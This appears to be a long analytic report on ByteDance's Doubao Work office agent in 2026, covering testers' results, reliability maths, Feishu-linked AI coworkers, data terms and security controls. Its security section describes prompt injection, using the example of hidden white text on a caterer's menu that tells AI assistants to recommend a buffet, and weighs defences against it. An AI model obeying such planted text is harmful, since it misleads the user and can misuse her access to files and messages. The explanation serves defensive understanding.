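A web page is the clearest example of how this can work. Its code is made up of nested elements, such as headings, pictures and buttons. When the user points at something, Doubao Work identifies the element under the cursor. The model then only has to write a replacement for that element, and the program can swap it in without changing the rest of the code.

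光子星球 asked for a new author introduction and a different label on the third article card of a web page, with nothing else changed. The testers compared the two versions screen by screen and found only those two changes. They rated this the best result of their five tests.

If a 10,000-token document needs a new 100-token passage, the model writes only those 100 tokens instead of all 10,000. At Doubao 2.1 Pro's developer price of 30 yuan per million output tokens, this cuts the cost of writing from 0.30 yuan to 0.003 yuan. The model still has to read enough of the document to make the change fit.

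This kind of editing can introduce inconsistencies, though. If a user corrects the sales total on slide nine, for example, and slide two quotes the old figure, slide two will still be wrong because the edit changes nothing else. For a change like this, the user needs to ask the agent to look through the whole file.

### Sharing a task among several agents

There are 13 types of work partner, and a user can combine several into a team. For a data report, DoNews suggests one agent for research, one for analysis and one for design. A lead agent divides the job among the others, and the screen shows which agent is working.

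One benefit is that each agent has less to read. In the earlier example, the record of a task grew by 2,000 tokens each round, and the model read all of it every time. Over 30 rounds, one agent would read 930,000 tokens. Three agents working ten rounds each would read 330,000 in total, plus whatever they pass to one another. Each agent can also load only the skills it needs.

The process is weakest at the handovers between agents. If the research agent mistakes a forecast for an actual result and passes on only the number, the analyst gets no sign of the error. The lead agent or the user has to check the work between stages.

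光子星球 chose three partners and asked them to survey a month of news about office AI tools, work out how to compare the products, and propose topics for articles. The testers checked the news items and links and found nothing invented. They did not give the same job to a single agent, so it is unclear whether the team did better than one agent would have.

### What the first testers found

In 光子星球's largest test, the agent read 116 articles stored on a cloud drive, all from the past three months, and built a web page with a card for each, including a one-sentence summary and labels. The testers found no clear mismatches in the cards they checked, but they didn't say how many they checked. If they checked 20 cards and ten of the 116 were wrong, they had about a one-in-seven chance of missing all ten.

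智东西 asked the agent for a travel website about the city of Dali. In about five minutes, the agent generated the text and pictures and added a moving background made with a video model.

AIX财经's results were more mixed. The agent wrote a marketing plan for a milk tea brand's autumn festival drinks, delivered it as a Feishu document and a presentation file, and added a speech. It then made three posters in a consistent style. But its comparison of office agents was so crowded with information that the main points were hard to find.

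The tester also asked for a table of articles written since the beginning of August, with links to the first draft and final version of each. Most of the table was right, but one article was missing its draft link and another its final link, and the tester had to go through the table to find these gaps.

In the last, harder test, the agent compared drafts with finished articles, worked out what the editors usually changed, and saved the lessons as a skill. The lessons included adding more about competitors and making judgements less confidently. When the tester ran the skill on part of a new article, the agent pointed out problems but made only small changes and left the main judgements unchanged. A company that stores its standards in a skill therefore still has to test whether the agent follows them.

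The testers said little about how much of a user's quota each task consumes. The Chinese technology outlet APPSO, which had early access to Doubao Work, reported that making three files used 1 per cent of a five-hour quota. At that rate, the quota would cover about 300 similar files. But three files are a small sample, and a long task in which the model operates a screen would probably use far more, because the model has to process a new image after nearly every action.

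These articles show that the main functions worked at launch, but they are weaker evidence of how often they work, because the testers chose the tasks themselves and mostly tried each one once. 智东西, which was enthusiastic, also thought it would take time to judge how stable the product is on complex tasks.

### Three agents, one spreadsheet and three totals

On 13 September the technology site 雷峰网 gave the same job to Doubao Work, WorkBuddy and Qianwen Office. Each received a messy sales record with 38 rows, which mixed date formats and units and included refunds, missing departments, orders from other quarters and an unusually large amount. The agents had to clean it up and produce a spreadsheet, a presentation and a summary. All three delivered the files, with working formulas and charts, according to 雷峰网's *拆解 WorkBuddy、千问办公和豆包工作，它们其实不是同一种产品* (2026). Their first-quarter totals were different:

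| Agent | Orders counted | Total (yuan) | North China (yuan) | Sales with no department (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qianwen Office | 33 | 1,351,900 | 434,400 | 22,100, kept as unassigned |
| WorkBuddy | 32 | 2,109,800 | 1,214,400 | Left out |
| Doubao Work | 34 | 2,131,900 | 1,214,400 | 22,100, marked for checking |

The highest total was 57.7 per cent above the lowest, and two decisions explain the whole difference. WorkBuddy dropped the sales with no department, worth 22,100 yuan. Qianwen Office's total for north China is 780,000 yuan lower than the others', which matches the value of the one abnormally large order. North China is the best-selling region only if that order is included; otherwise it is east China, with 539,400 yuan.

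Nobody could tell from the spreadsheet alone whether the large order was genuine. An employee would ask the salesperson, but an agent might decide without asking and put the result in a finished chart, where a manager may take it as fact. A user can reduce this risk by asking the agent to list doubtful rows and their effect on the total before it makes any slides.

The agents checked their work in different ways, according to their logs. Qianwen Office tested its own work and found that it had deleted normal orders and missed the abnormal one. In WorkBuddy, a main agent recalculated a sub-agent's work and corrected nine errors. Doubao Work made no such errors in this run, but it copied the 38 rows into its scripts by hand twice, and its main check was whether the numbers in the different files agreed. That check would not have caught a wrongly copied figure if the same figure was used in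 every file.

雷峰网 used the same computer, network and default settings for all three agents, but it did not control everything, and the logs were not equally complete. The three polished reports disagreed about their most basic number, but one run can't establish which agent is most accurate.

### Why long tasks fail

By the calculation used earlier for the ten-step task, a 20-step task succeeds about 67 per cent of the time if each step is 98 per cent reliable (0.98^20), and about 36 per cent if each is 95 per cent reliable (0.95^20). Twenty steps is not many. In 郑's example, an agent preparing a financial report has to download attachments from an email, organise the data in Excel, fill in a form on an internal system and send the report for approval. Each part may take several clicks.

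Checks make a large difference. If the agent notices and repairs four out of five errors, the results change as follows:

| Success at each step | 20 steps, no repairs | 20 steps, four in five errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 92% |
| 95% | 36% | 82% |

An agent can also retry after a failure. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, repeating the whole 20-step task once after a failure raises the chance of success from 67 to 89 per cent. It works better to check the work partway through. Dividing the task into four stages of five steps, checking the result of each stage, and repeating a failed stage at most once raises the chance of success to about 96 per cent and takes fewer extra steps.

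But these calculations assume that somebody recognises every failed attempt and that repeated attempts at a task are independent. The second assumption is often wrong. *doubao-seed-2.0-pro* (2026), a test page for an earlier ByteDance model running in the agent OpenClaw, gives results for 102 tasks with three attempts at each. The average success rate for one attempt was 50.2 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, the model would have solved about 88 per cent of the tasks at least once and 13 per cent all three times. It actually solved 57.5 per cent at least once and 41.6 per cent all three times.

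So the model failed every attempt at more than 40 per cent of the tasks, and a retry would have helped with only about one task in six. Trae Agent's coding experiment had a similar pattern. Retries help with accidents, such as a click that misses a button, but do little if the model cannot do the task or has misunderstood the request. They can also do harm, for example if the agent sends the same invoice twice.

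Tasks that cross several programs remain very difficult. 郑 reports that Doubao 2.1 Pro fully completed two of the 106 such tasks in SaaS-Bench (1.9 per cent), which come from company settings. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with four (3.8 per cent), although it passed 43.9 per cent of the individual checkpoints. These results are for the models, and Doubao Work's own tools might improve on them. They are still a useful check on the launch results, since most tasks in the launch tests involved only one or two programs.

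Whether a task's steps depend on each other matters as well as its length. Cropping 40 photographs may take more than a hundred actions, but one bad crop doesn't affect the other 39. At 98 per cent accuracy per picture, about one would be bad, and the user can find it by looking through the folder. In a financial report, however, an error in the second step can change every later figure.

### Whether office work needs its own app

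ByteDance separated its office agent from its chatbot, at least in name, while OpenAI and Anthropic put theirs into their existing chat apps. OpenAI says a control in the ChatGPT desktop app's message box now lets users choose between local and cloud tasks. Users can start a cloud task on the desktop and continue it on the web or a phone, so a single app can offer much the same choice of where to work as Doubao Work.

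One argument for a separate app is Doubao's image. Many people know Doubao as a friendly companion that offers emotional support, and 光子星球 thinks ByteDance wanted its office product to look more professional. The new logo's colours are closer to Feishu's. A more professional look may help salespeople persuade finance departments, though it doesn't improve the agent.

Doubao Work keeps a floating window and a small control button on the desktop, so the user can drag a document there and ask about it without first opening another program. AI钦天监's *豆包工作，比你想象的更能打* (2026), a column on the business site 虎嗅, argues more boldly that ByteDance could use this feature to place itself between people and their computers and push WorkBuddy aside. But ByteDance could have added the same button to the office mode in the ordinary Doubao desktop program, and Tencent could copy the feature in WorkBuddy, which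 is also a desktop program.

People in the industry also distinguish products designed around AI from older software with AI added. One specialist told 光子星球 that the way to tell them apart is to ask whether the product would still be useful without AI. This is a reasonable argument against hiding an agent in a word processor's menu, but not against putting one in a chat app, which would also be useless without AI.

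雷峰网 points out that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all kept their coding agents separate from their office agents, although the technology overlaps. Programmers can check code by running tests, but office workers often have to judge for themselves whether a result is right, so the two groups need different on-screen tools. The difference between chat and office work is smaller, because a task often begins as a question. For example, someone who asks why sales fell in July may then want a report for her director, and in a single app she can ask for it in the same conversation.

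雷峰网 warns that if four products from one company compete for the same user, that user ends up with four sets of permissions and four records of their work. ByteDance merged its teams partly to avoid such duplication, and strictly separating Doubao from Doubao Work would have brought some of it back.

A better reason for a separate app is that employers want to control the agent that reads their files without managing their employees' private chats. DoNews reports that Doubao Work keeps personal and company data apart. Separate accounts within one app could do this too, but two programs with different names make it easier for employees to tell which one they are using.

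Users can install Doubao Work separately or switch to it inside Doubao, and they send it remote instructions through the Doubao phone app. ByteDance's decision to offer both options seems sensible, since the 382 million people who already have Doubao can try the office agent without installing anything new, while employers can choose the separate program.

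## August to December 2026: what Feishu adds, and the AI coworkers

Anyone who installs Doubao Work can have it research a topic or make slides. For users who log in with a Feishu account, the agent can also search their company's chats, documents, meeting notes and calendars. At the launch, DoNews called this the product's biggest difference from ordinary agents. By December, a company could also create an agent with its own entry in the Feishu staff directory, for a whole team to share.

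### What a Feishu login opens

After the login, the agent can read what the user herself may read in Feishu. Each kind of record is useful for something different:

| Record | What the agent can get from it |
|---|---|
| Chats | Decisions, complaints and promises that nobody wrote down elsewhere |
| Documents and tables | Plans, figures and earlier reports |
| Meeting notes | What people agreed, and who took on which task |
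| Calendars | When a meeting took place and when the next one is due |
| Staff structure | Who works in which department and who reports to whom |

Together these records make up the company context. A model can learn how to write a project summary from its training, but not what the purchasing department objected to last Tuesday.

The agent has to search these records because they are far too long to read in full. If 200 employees each write 50 messages a day, they produce 2.5 million messages in 250 working days. At 20 tokens per message, that makes 50 million tokens, which would cost 300 yuan to read once at Doubao 2.1 Pro's developer price. The agent's answer depends on the search as well as the model. If the search misses the message that cancelled an order, even a very good model will report the order as still open.

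Agents can operate Feishu through text commands, much as they can operate Alibaba's DingTalk. They could use 247 functions this way in March and 767 in September, and the share of commands that succeeded rose from 78 to 95 per cent, according to 智东西's *飞书8.0全面拥抱Agent，豆包工作伙伴发布，字节持续猛攻企业Agent* (2026). By the earlier ten-step calculation, the chance that ten commands all work the first time rises from about 8 to 60 per cent, though an agent can often repeat a failed command.

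### One summary with and without Feishu

Suppose a project manager runs a group chat about new packaging for a range of drinks. The group has written 300 messages this week, and her director wants a one-page summary.

Without the Feishu login, she has to collect the material herself. She copies the messages, downloads the notes of Wednesday's meeting and gives both to Doubao Work, which writes the page. The page may mention Chen's objection to the cost but not that he is the head of purchasing, because the uploaded material doesn't include his job title. She then saves the page as a file, opens her chat program and sends it to the director. If he wants a change, she has to go back to Doubao Work and send a second file.

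With the login, she can type one instruction: summarise this week's discussion in the packaging group and send it to my manager. The task could go like this:

1. The agent finds the group and reads the messages since Monday.
2. One message refers to "what we agreed on Wednesday". The agent finds the meeting in her calendar and opens the notes.
3. It opens a budget that somebody linked in the chat.
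4. It looks up Chen in the staff structure and adds his job to the summary.
5. It writes the summary as a Feishu document and shows it to her.
6. She approves it, and the agent sends her director the link. The message carries a "Sent by Doubao" label, so he knows that she did not type it herself.

The director can comment on the document and open the agent in a panel beside the text to make changes. Everyone works on the same copy.

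The model is the same in both cases, so the summary may be no better written, but she saves the time of collecting the material and sending the result. However, unless she copies the messages herself, she may not know what the agent has read. It may overlook a second group in which the designers dropped the whole idea, and the summary would look just as complete. The summary may also include a remark that the group did not intend for the director, so she should read the draft before approving it.

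The finished document stays in Feishu, where colleagues can edit and reuse it. According to DoNews, this can improve the agent's work by giving it more context for the next task. Mistakes can also accumulate. If the summary gives the wrong delivery date and nobody corrects it, the agent may find that date a month later and treat it as a company record.

Other companies' agents can use Feishu too. WorkBuddy has connected to it since March, and Feishu's chief executive, Xie Xin, told the September audience that Feishu was the first Chinese messaging platform to connect to OpenClaw, 智东西 reports. ByteDance says Doubao Work's advantages are that it shares Feishu's accounts, can draw on fuller context than outside agents and is available throughout Feishu, according to 财经网's *与豆包工作原生融合，飞书发布 8.0 版* (2026). This is convenient, but a competitor with good connectors could carry out most of the steps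 in the packaging example.

### From Aily to the AI coworker

Feishu released its own agent, Aily, on 19 March 2026, before Doubao Work existed. Each user had their own Aily. CnTechPost's *ByteDance expands AI push with Feishu's answer to OpenClaw* (2026) describes the agent as a dedicated office assistant that users could activate with one click. It handled tasks such as daily reports and message tracking, according to Ren's *ByteDance's Feishu Updates OpenClaw-Style AI Agent* (2026).

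Sources give two dates for Doubao Work Partner. A DoNews columnist wrote that Feishu gave Aily this name on 14 August, while ByteDance later announced that it had released the partner in September. Both dates are probably right, because ByteDance seems to have used the name for two different things. In August it was a new name for the existing assistant. On 15 September ByteDance presented a shared agent for teams under the same name, which 财经网 calls an entirely new product. The columnist also treats the team agent as new that day in *豆包工作打出“团队Agent”牌，Workbuddy、千问会跟吗？*. Both differ from the "work partners" in the Doubao app, which a single user combines for her own task.

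| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whom the agent serves |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Feishu releases the Aily agent | One user |
| 14 August | Feishu renames Aily as Doubao Work Partner | One user |
| 25 August | Doubao Work replaces the company edition of Doubao inside Feishu | One user |
| 15 September | ByteDance presents a new Doubao Work Partner | A team, at selected companies |
| 3 December | ByteDance renames it the AI coworker and opens it to all Feishu company customers | A team |

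TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 companies had connected to the service by 3 December and that new customers received a 14-day free trial. The number of companies does not show how many of their employees use an AI coworker, or how often.

ByteDance calls the product the first team agent in China, but the idea came from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team can build once and use together, which OpenAI had offered since April. Anthropic's Claude Tag, a shared agent in the workplace chat program Slack, is the closer precedent. Members of the Claude Code team estimated that they did 70 to 80 per cent of their work through it, but they are programmers at the company that makes it.

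### Whose agent is it?

An ordinary Doubao Work agent takes instructions from one employee and uses her permissions to access the company's files. A team agent needs its own permissions, according to *豆包工作和飞书，把中国第一个团队Agent拉进了工作群* (2026) by the media company ifanr (爱范儿).

An AI coworker has its own account, so it doesn't depend on any one employee's. If the packaging project's manager goes on leave, her colleagues can still give the coworker tasks, and it keeps its record of the project. With personal agents, five members of the group might each explain the project to their own agent and receive summaries that disagree.

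People who share an AI coworker can give it conflicting instructions, a problem that a personal agent does not have. A designer may ask it to record the deadline as the 10th, and a buyer may ask for the 12th. Both have the right to give it tasks, so somebody has to decide whose instruction it follows. Its mistakes are also harder to trace to the person who asked for the work than a personal agent's are. Part of ByteDance's solution is to give each coworker a human manager, but this helps only if the manager checks what the agent does.

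When the Trae and Coze teams joined Doubao in August, it was still an open question whether an office agent should belong to one employee or a whole team, and ByteDance now sells both kinds.

### Setting up a coworker

Testers at APPSO, ifanr's technology outlet, had used the partner since September. They set it up again for the December release, this time with a fixed job. 爱范儿's *入职要老板审批，上班是个e 人，豆包工作 AI 同事让我们离不开了* (2026) describes a process much like hiring an employee:

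1. A company administrator gives staff permission to create AI coworkers.
2. An employee opens the AI coworker app in Feishu and chooses a name and a picture.
3. She assigns the agent to a department, names its direct manager and sets which colleagues it may work with.
4. The administrator approves the request, and the agent appears in the company directory.
5. The team describes the agent's duties and adds it to the relevant group chats.

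The department and manager listed for each agent help the company keep track of its agents. If 40 teams each create an agent and one of them sends strange messages, an administrator can check the directory to see which department is responsible for it.

### How staff give it work

Employees can mention the coworker by name in a chat or document, as they would a colleague. It can make documents, spreadsheets, slides, images, videos and web pages, arrange appointments, handle approvals, and send and receive company email, according to 上观新闻's *豆包工作向企业开放 “AI同事”，支持团队共用AI、协同开展工作* (2026).

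APPSO made its AI coworker a project coordinator and added it to the editorial and video teams' groups. When an editor shares a news story, the coworker can look for background, find similar topics in earlier discussions and add the idea to a table of planned articles. If the article needs a video, it can check the filming schedule in the video team's group and send the dates to the editor. Staff can also have it change a deadline in the table without opening the table.

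It can also join meetings if the organiser turns on AI summaries and allows agents to take part. For example, if someone asks which articles are unfinished that week, the coworker checks the table and the group chats, contacts a colleague if information is missing, and reports back while the others discuss the next item. Afterwards it can create tasks and remind people of them before they are due. The test article doesn't report how often these answers were right, and a wrong answer can do harm because people in a meeting may act on it at once.

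The coworker can also act without a new request. In an early test, APPSO told it to help whenever someone in the group asked for a certain kind of assistance, and it saved this as a standing instruction. At the September presentation, ByteDance showed an AI coworker that found a problem in a project, analysed it and fixed it. When a task needed permission from someone more senior, the coworker asked that person and brought the reply back to the group. Because this was ByteDance's own demonstration, it is better evidence of how the product is meant to behave than of how it performs in ordinary use.

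In a more demanding job in APPSO's September test, the team voted on improvements to a tool it had made for formatting articles, including a new download format. The partner changed the code and returned a new version in less than ten minutes. A colleague then found a bug, and the partner asked for screenshots and a screen recording to trace it. A shared agent suits this kind of work well because the people who reported the bug did not have to explain the project again to an agent of their own.

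The team also shares the coworker's memory. One editor can correct how it writes prices or model names, and it applies the correction to everyone's later tasks. Administrators can inspect and edit this memory, and staff can turn a proven method into a skill. But if an editor gives the coworker an outdated rule, ten colleagues may receive the same error before anyone checks the memory.

### Reaching customer and production systems

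Much company work happens outside Feishu. A sales team keeps contacts in a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a warehouse records stock in another program, and a factory tracks output in a manufacturing execution system (MES). An agent that can read only Feishu might write a correct message about a late order, but an employee would still have to open the order system and change the date.

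爱范儿 describes two ways for a coworker to reach these programs:

- **Through an interface for software:** many systems have an API, which lets one program request data or actions from another. The company can use a connector or write its own plugin, and choose which actions to offer, such as looking up an order or updating stock.
- **Through the screen:** older programs may have no API. The coworker can then open pages, click buttons and fill in forms, like an ordinary Doubao Work agent.

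An API is usually quicker and more reliable where one exists, but the screen method saves a company from having to replace an old system first.

The company also chooses how the coworker logs in. It can act with the access of the employee who handles the task, or use one service account for everyone. With a single account, the company must stop people from using the coworker to reach records they aren't allowed to open themselves. As 凤凰网 points out, an agent that can read a file should not necessarily be allowed to change it.

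### Two companies' figures

The dairy company Adopt A Cow (认养一头牛) uses four AI coworkers in its supply chain. One calculates whether the company will have too much or too little milk, and the other three track production, transfers between warehouses, and orders. If a production line breaks down, a coworker can take the details from a chat message, update the records, calculate the likely shortage using fixed rules, and send a plan to the person responsible. After that person confirms the plan, the coworker carries it out and records the result in the company's system.

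The company told 爱范儿 that its daily milk calculation now takes 30 minutes instead of four hours, and that it can send out warnings of an imbalance 48 hours ahead. It isn't clear whether the four hours were all one employee's working time, which would mean a saving of 3.5 hours of labour a day, or included waiting for colleagues to send their numbers. If most of the time was waiting, the company gets its answer sooner but saves much less labour.

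The article also says that the system has run for four months, which puts its start around the beginning of August, about six weeks before ByteDance presented the team agent. The company may have begun with an earlier test version or a different tool, so the improvement can't all be credited to the product ByteDance opened to customers in December.

Hengan (恒安), which makes tissues and hygiene products, uses a coworker for returned goods. Sometimes a warehouse has received a parcel but has not yet entered it in its records, and customer service staff have to ask several people where it is. The coworker recognises such questions in group chats, checks the order and warehouse systems, and then follows a few rules:

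- If the goods have arrived but customer service has not created a return, it reminds customer service.
- If the return exists but the warehouse has not booked the goods in, it reminds the warehouse.
- If nothing has happened after three days, it escalates the case.
- If the case is complicated or unclear, it passes it to a person.

Hengan reports that it went from a trial to nationwide use in 11 days. The system covers 13 warehouses and 64 service providers and handles more than 1,000 queries and reminders a day. Response time fell from about three minutes to 30 seconds. If an employee previously spent the full three minutes on every request, saving 2.5 minutes on each of 1,000 requests would free about 42 hours a day, or the work of five people.

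But even if the coworker finds within 30 seconds that the warehouse is late, the customer still has to wait for the warehouse before getting a refund. The average time from a parcel's arrival to the end of the case would be a better measure, but Hengan's figures do not include it.

Both companies supplied their own numbers after taking part in ByteDance's joint trials. The numbers may well be accurate, but they come from two of more than 1,000 companies, and customers with disappointing results are less likely to appear in a launch article. The figures also leave out errors and costs. If the milk calculation takes 30 minutes but misses a surplus once a month, the spoiled milk could cost more than the company saved in labour.

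爱范儿 acknowledges that much of this work already followed clear rules, and that employees mainly moved information between systems and chats. Hengan's process is close to a workflow, and a workflow might respond just as quickly at a lower cost. The reported savings are measured against the old manual process, so they don't show how much of the gain required an agent.

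## August to December 2026: permissions, data protection and security

An agent that can search a company's chats and update its stock records can also leak the chats or corrupt the records. The controls ByteDance announced with Doubao Work in August 2026 are designed mainly to stop employees from seeing or spending more than they should. They offer less protection against outsiders who mislead the agent.

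### The published controls

Besides limiting the agent to its user's own Feishu permissions and keeping personal data apart from company data, ByteDance announced controls on devices, quotas, encryption and audit records. DoNews lists them in its launch report but gives no technical details. Controls of these kinds normally work as follows:

| Control | What it normally does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
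| Inherited permissions | Stops the agent from opening files that its user can't open | Correct permissions that were too generous to begin with |
| Separate personal and company data | Keeps private chats out of the company's records, and company files out of private ones | Help if an employee pastes a contract into her private account |
| Device control | Blocks computers that the company has not approved | Stop an approved computer from opening a misleading file |
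| Quotas | Limits how much a person or team can use | Stop a leak that takes only one short message |
| Encryption | Makes stolen or intercepted data unreadable without the key | Hide the text from the agent, which has to read it |
| Audit log | Records what the agent did and for whom | Undo it |

Somebody, or some software, also has to review the audit log. If 500 employees each give the agent ten tasks a day and each task takes 30 actions, the log grows by 150,000 entries a day. An administrator can search it after a complaint, but she won't notice one strange email among the other entries unless the system alerts her.

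The log can also become a security risk if it records the text of every document the agent opens, because it then holds a second copy of the company's secrets. Huawei Cloud's office agent, OfficeClaw, automatically masks and encrypts sensitive user data in its logs, according to 环球网's *华为云OfficeClaw办公智能体启动邀测 打造企业级Agent专家团队*.

### Old sharing mistakes become easier to find

Doubao Work inherits Feishu's permissions, including any mistakes in them. Suppose someone in human resources shared a salary table with the whole company instead of just her department. For two years, nobody outside the department opens it because they don't know it exists. Then an employee asks Doubao Work what the company usually pays new designers, and the agent finds the table within seconds. The agent has broken no rule, because the employee already had permission to open the table.

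Even a careful company may have many files with the wrong sharing setting. If the error affects one in a thousand documents, a company with 100,000 documents has 100 such files. Looking for them before turning on the agent is much less trouble than doing so after an employee has found one.

Feishu had tools for protecting documents before Doubao Work existed. Feishu's *Admin*, a help page for administrators, describes secure labels, which sort documents by the level of protection they need. The administrator also decides which employees may use which labels. A company could label its salary tables as restricted, for example, though it should test whether the agent respects the label.

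Staff changes are another weak point. When an employee leaves, the company has to transfer her document and calendar permissions to someone else, according to a Feishu help page from May 2025. An AI coworker has its own account, so its access does not automatically end when its manager leaves, and somebody has to decide whether it still needs that access.

The risks are greater for AI coworkers because they can also change records in a company's customer and production systems. The company might reasonably let an AI coworker read every stock record but change only those of one warehouse.

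### Which terms cover the data

The rules for an employee's data depend on the account she uses. Doubao's consumer privacy policy has explicitly covered the content of conversations and searches since March 2024, according to *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age* (Hu, 2024). ByteDance promised to keep personal information only as long as needed to provide the service. These terms are old and apply to the chatbot, so they are a poor guide to Doubao Work. But if an employee pastes a contract into her private Doubao account, consumer terms apply to it, and her employer's administrators can't control or audit what happens to it.

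ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, has a separate agreement for business customers. Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) sets out both sides' duties for customer data and personal information. The addendum applies to Volcano Engine's products unless the customer has a special agreement, and it overrides conflicting data terms in other contracts. It is less clear whether it covers Doubao Work, because Doubao's team makes the product while Volcano Engine's president runs the sales staff. A buyer should have the contract specify which data terms apply.

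An employer that lets an agent read chats and staff records hands over a good deal of personal information. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires an agreement when one company processes personal information on behalf of another. The processing company may not pass the work to a third company without the customer's consent.

In October, ByteDance turned on other companies' models by default for team and company customers. If ByteDance runs a model on its own servers, an employee's request may never leave ByteDance, but if the model's developer runs it, the request and any attached files go to that developer. An employer with confidential customer records should find out which applies to each model before leaving it on.

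Buyers should also check what each setting does, since the telemetry switch in ByteDance's own Trae turned off only part of the data collection.

### How text in a file can mislead an agent

Prompt injection is text placed in a page, file or message that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. It is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of each file as text. The model has been trained to follow instructions but has no completely reliable way to tell whose they are.

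For example, an office manager might ask her agent to compare the menus of three caterers for a staff lunch and recommend one. One caterer has written at the bottom of its menu, in white letters on a white background, that AI assistants should recommend the vegetarian buffet. The manager can't see the line, but the agent reads it with the rest of the file. A good agent ignores the instruction, but if the agent is misled, it recommends the buffet and gives plausible reasons.

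Nobody has exceeded any permission here. The manager and the agent may both read the menu, and the agent may also write a recommendation. The file is encrypted, the computer is approved, and the audit log correctly records that the agent opened three menus and wrote a page. Inherited permissions limit what a misled agent can access, but the agent can still misuse that access.

An agent's mistake does little harm if the staff only get a lunch they might not have chosen. The same mistake is more serious if the agent can also open private files and send messages to people outside the company. A personal Doubao Work agent may have access to years of its user's chats, and an AI coworker can send company email.

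The virtual desktop keeps a misled agent away from the rest of the computer, but it can't protect information that the task requires. An agent that must read a customer list to answer a customer's email has both the list and a way to send it, wherever it runs.

### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

Ordinary mistakes happen by chance, but someone who plants instructions can keep trying. If an agent ignores 99 per cent of planted instructions and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). If the user also reviews each risky action and catches nine out of ten bad ones, the chance falls to about 10 per cent (1 − 0.999^100). Real attempts are not independent, because a person who finds wording that works will use it again.

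The review is therefore worth having, but it depends on the user's attention, as does her approval of the list of 80 files on her phone. It works best for a few important actions, such as sending a file outside the company. If the agent asks her to approve everything, she will soon do so without reading.

A company can also divide the work so that no single agent has everything it needs to do harm. One agent could read suppliers' emails and enter only the order number, delivery date and quantity in a table. A second agent, with access to the stock system, could read the table but not the emails. An instruction planted in an email can't reach the second agent because it doesn't fit in a field that accepts only dates. A supplier could still give a false date. The arrangement also takes more effort to build and is less flexible than a single agent, but it may be worthwhile for routine jobs such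 as these.

Other makers treat protection during the task as a separate matter. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), published eight days before Doubao Work's launch, lists agent identities, access management, auditing, human involvement and "runtime protections", which work while the agent runs. ByteDance's launch list has close equivalents for access management and auditing, and its AI coworkers have identities, but nothing on the list clearly corresponds to runtime protection. ByteDance may well have such protection, since the list was not meant to be complete, but a buyer can't judge it from the name of a control.

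Huawei was more direct when it opened OfficeClaw for testing in April 2026. It named prompt injection as a core risk for company agents, along with loss of control over permissions and data privacy. OfficeClaw has guardrails on tool calls, which is sensible because a separate check can block a file transfer even if the model follows a planted instruction.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) is written for the security, legal, compliance and IT staff who have to approve such a purchase. It covers the controls on OpenAI's shared agents, including approval for actions when needed. The overview gives customers specific promises to check, but it is OpenAI's own description of the controls, not a test of them.

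Doubao Work's best-known test result does not measure its security. In October 2026 the Chinese testing organisation SuperCLUE tested eight office agents on 13 kinds of task, covering document handling, writing and data analysis, and Doubao Work came first, according to 中金在线's *SuperCLUE办公AI测评* (2026). The reviewers who tried Doubao Work at its launch also gave it ordinary jobs, such as sorting downloads and making slides. An agent can do all of these well and still follow an instruction planted in a menu. A model that is very good at following instructions may even need more protection from planted ones.

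### The two certifications

At the launch, ByteDance also presented Doubao Work as one of the first office agents in China to pass two certifications, an office-agent capability test and a cloud benchmark. Neither DoNews nor 龙 names the body that awarded them, the tasks or the pass mark. The certifications' names suggest that they cover what the agent can do and how it performs in the cloud. They may include some security checks, but a buyer would need to see the criteria to know.

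Tencent has made similar claims in slightly more detail. Its WorkBuddy was among the first products to pass an agent assessment by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The assessment covered 57 items in five areas, according to *头部企业的AI底座，为何选择WorkBuddy？* (市象, 2026), a column that reads like advertising. The column presents the result as an answer to customers' security worries, but the number of items does not show how many concern security or how hard they are.

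CAICT also has a separate security assessment. On 8 July, at a conference in Beijing, it announced the first results for company agents similar to OpenClaw. 千龙网's *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布* (2026), which draws on company material, reports that Shouya Claw (兽牙Claw), from the Chinese AI company Unisound, passed. Its security features include a sandbox and a full audit trail. The separate security assessment is a good reason not to treat a capability certificate as proof of security.

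A pass would show only that a product met the criteria on the day it was tested. ByteDance later added shared agents with their own permissions to Doubao Work, followed by outside models two months after the launch. An agent that resists planted text with one model may not resist it with another, so a certificate from August is weak evidence about the product companies were using in December. An attack test repeated after each major update, with the number of attempts and failures reported, would be much more useful.

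### Standards for agents

China was still writing some of the standards for these products in 2026. Huawei Cloud was helping CAICT draft technical and application requirements for OpenClaw-style assistants. Companies that build agents are valuable contributors because they know where agents fail, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own products can meet.

A series of national standards on connecting agents was further along. The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the work. At a meeting about the standards on 14 September, Kingsoft Office became the first Chinese maker of AI office software with its own node for issuing agent identity codes, according to 紫牛新闻's *WPS获颁AI办公行业国家级权威认证* (2026). Its agents, WPS Lingxi and WPS Comate, received identities that other agents can recognise and verify.

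Such codes will matter more as agents from different companies begin to deal with each other. If a supplier's agent writes to a customer's AI coworker about a late delivery, the coworker can use the code to check that the message really comes from that agent. This prevents impersonation, but the message may still be unsafe to obey. The caterer in the lunch example was real, and verifying its identity would not have removed the hidden line from its menu.

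## September to December 2026: what became of Trae and Coze

The August plan did not define what it meant to "combine" TRAE Work and Coze with Doubao. Neither Trae nor Coze closed entirely, but in October ByteDance merged TRAE Work into a larger Trae application, and three weeks later it set closing dates for Coze's company plans.

### One Trae with two modes

On 9 October ByteDance merged TRAE Work and its code editor, then called TraeCode, into one application named Trae. In Agent mode, the user starts from a goal. A beginner can build a demo step by step, and an experienced developer can run several agents on different projects at once, according to ITBear's *TraeWork与TraeCode融合，TRAE升级为全链路开发平台* (2026). IDE mode is the full editor, for detailed changes and debugging within one project.

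TRAE Work's office functions, including scheduled tasks, carried over. Trae also has templates for product plans and data analysis, and it keeps a project's code changes, Word files, slides and videos in one place.

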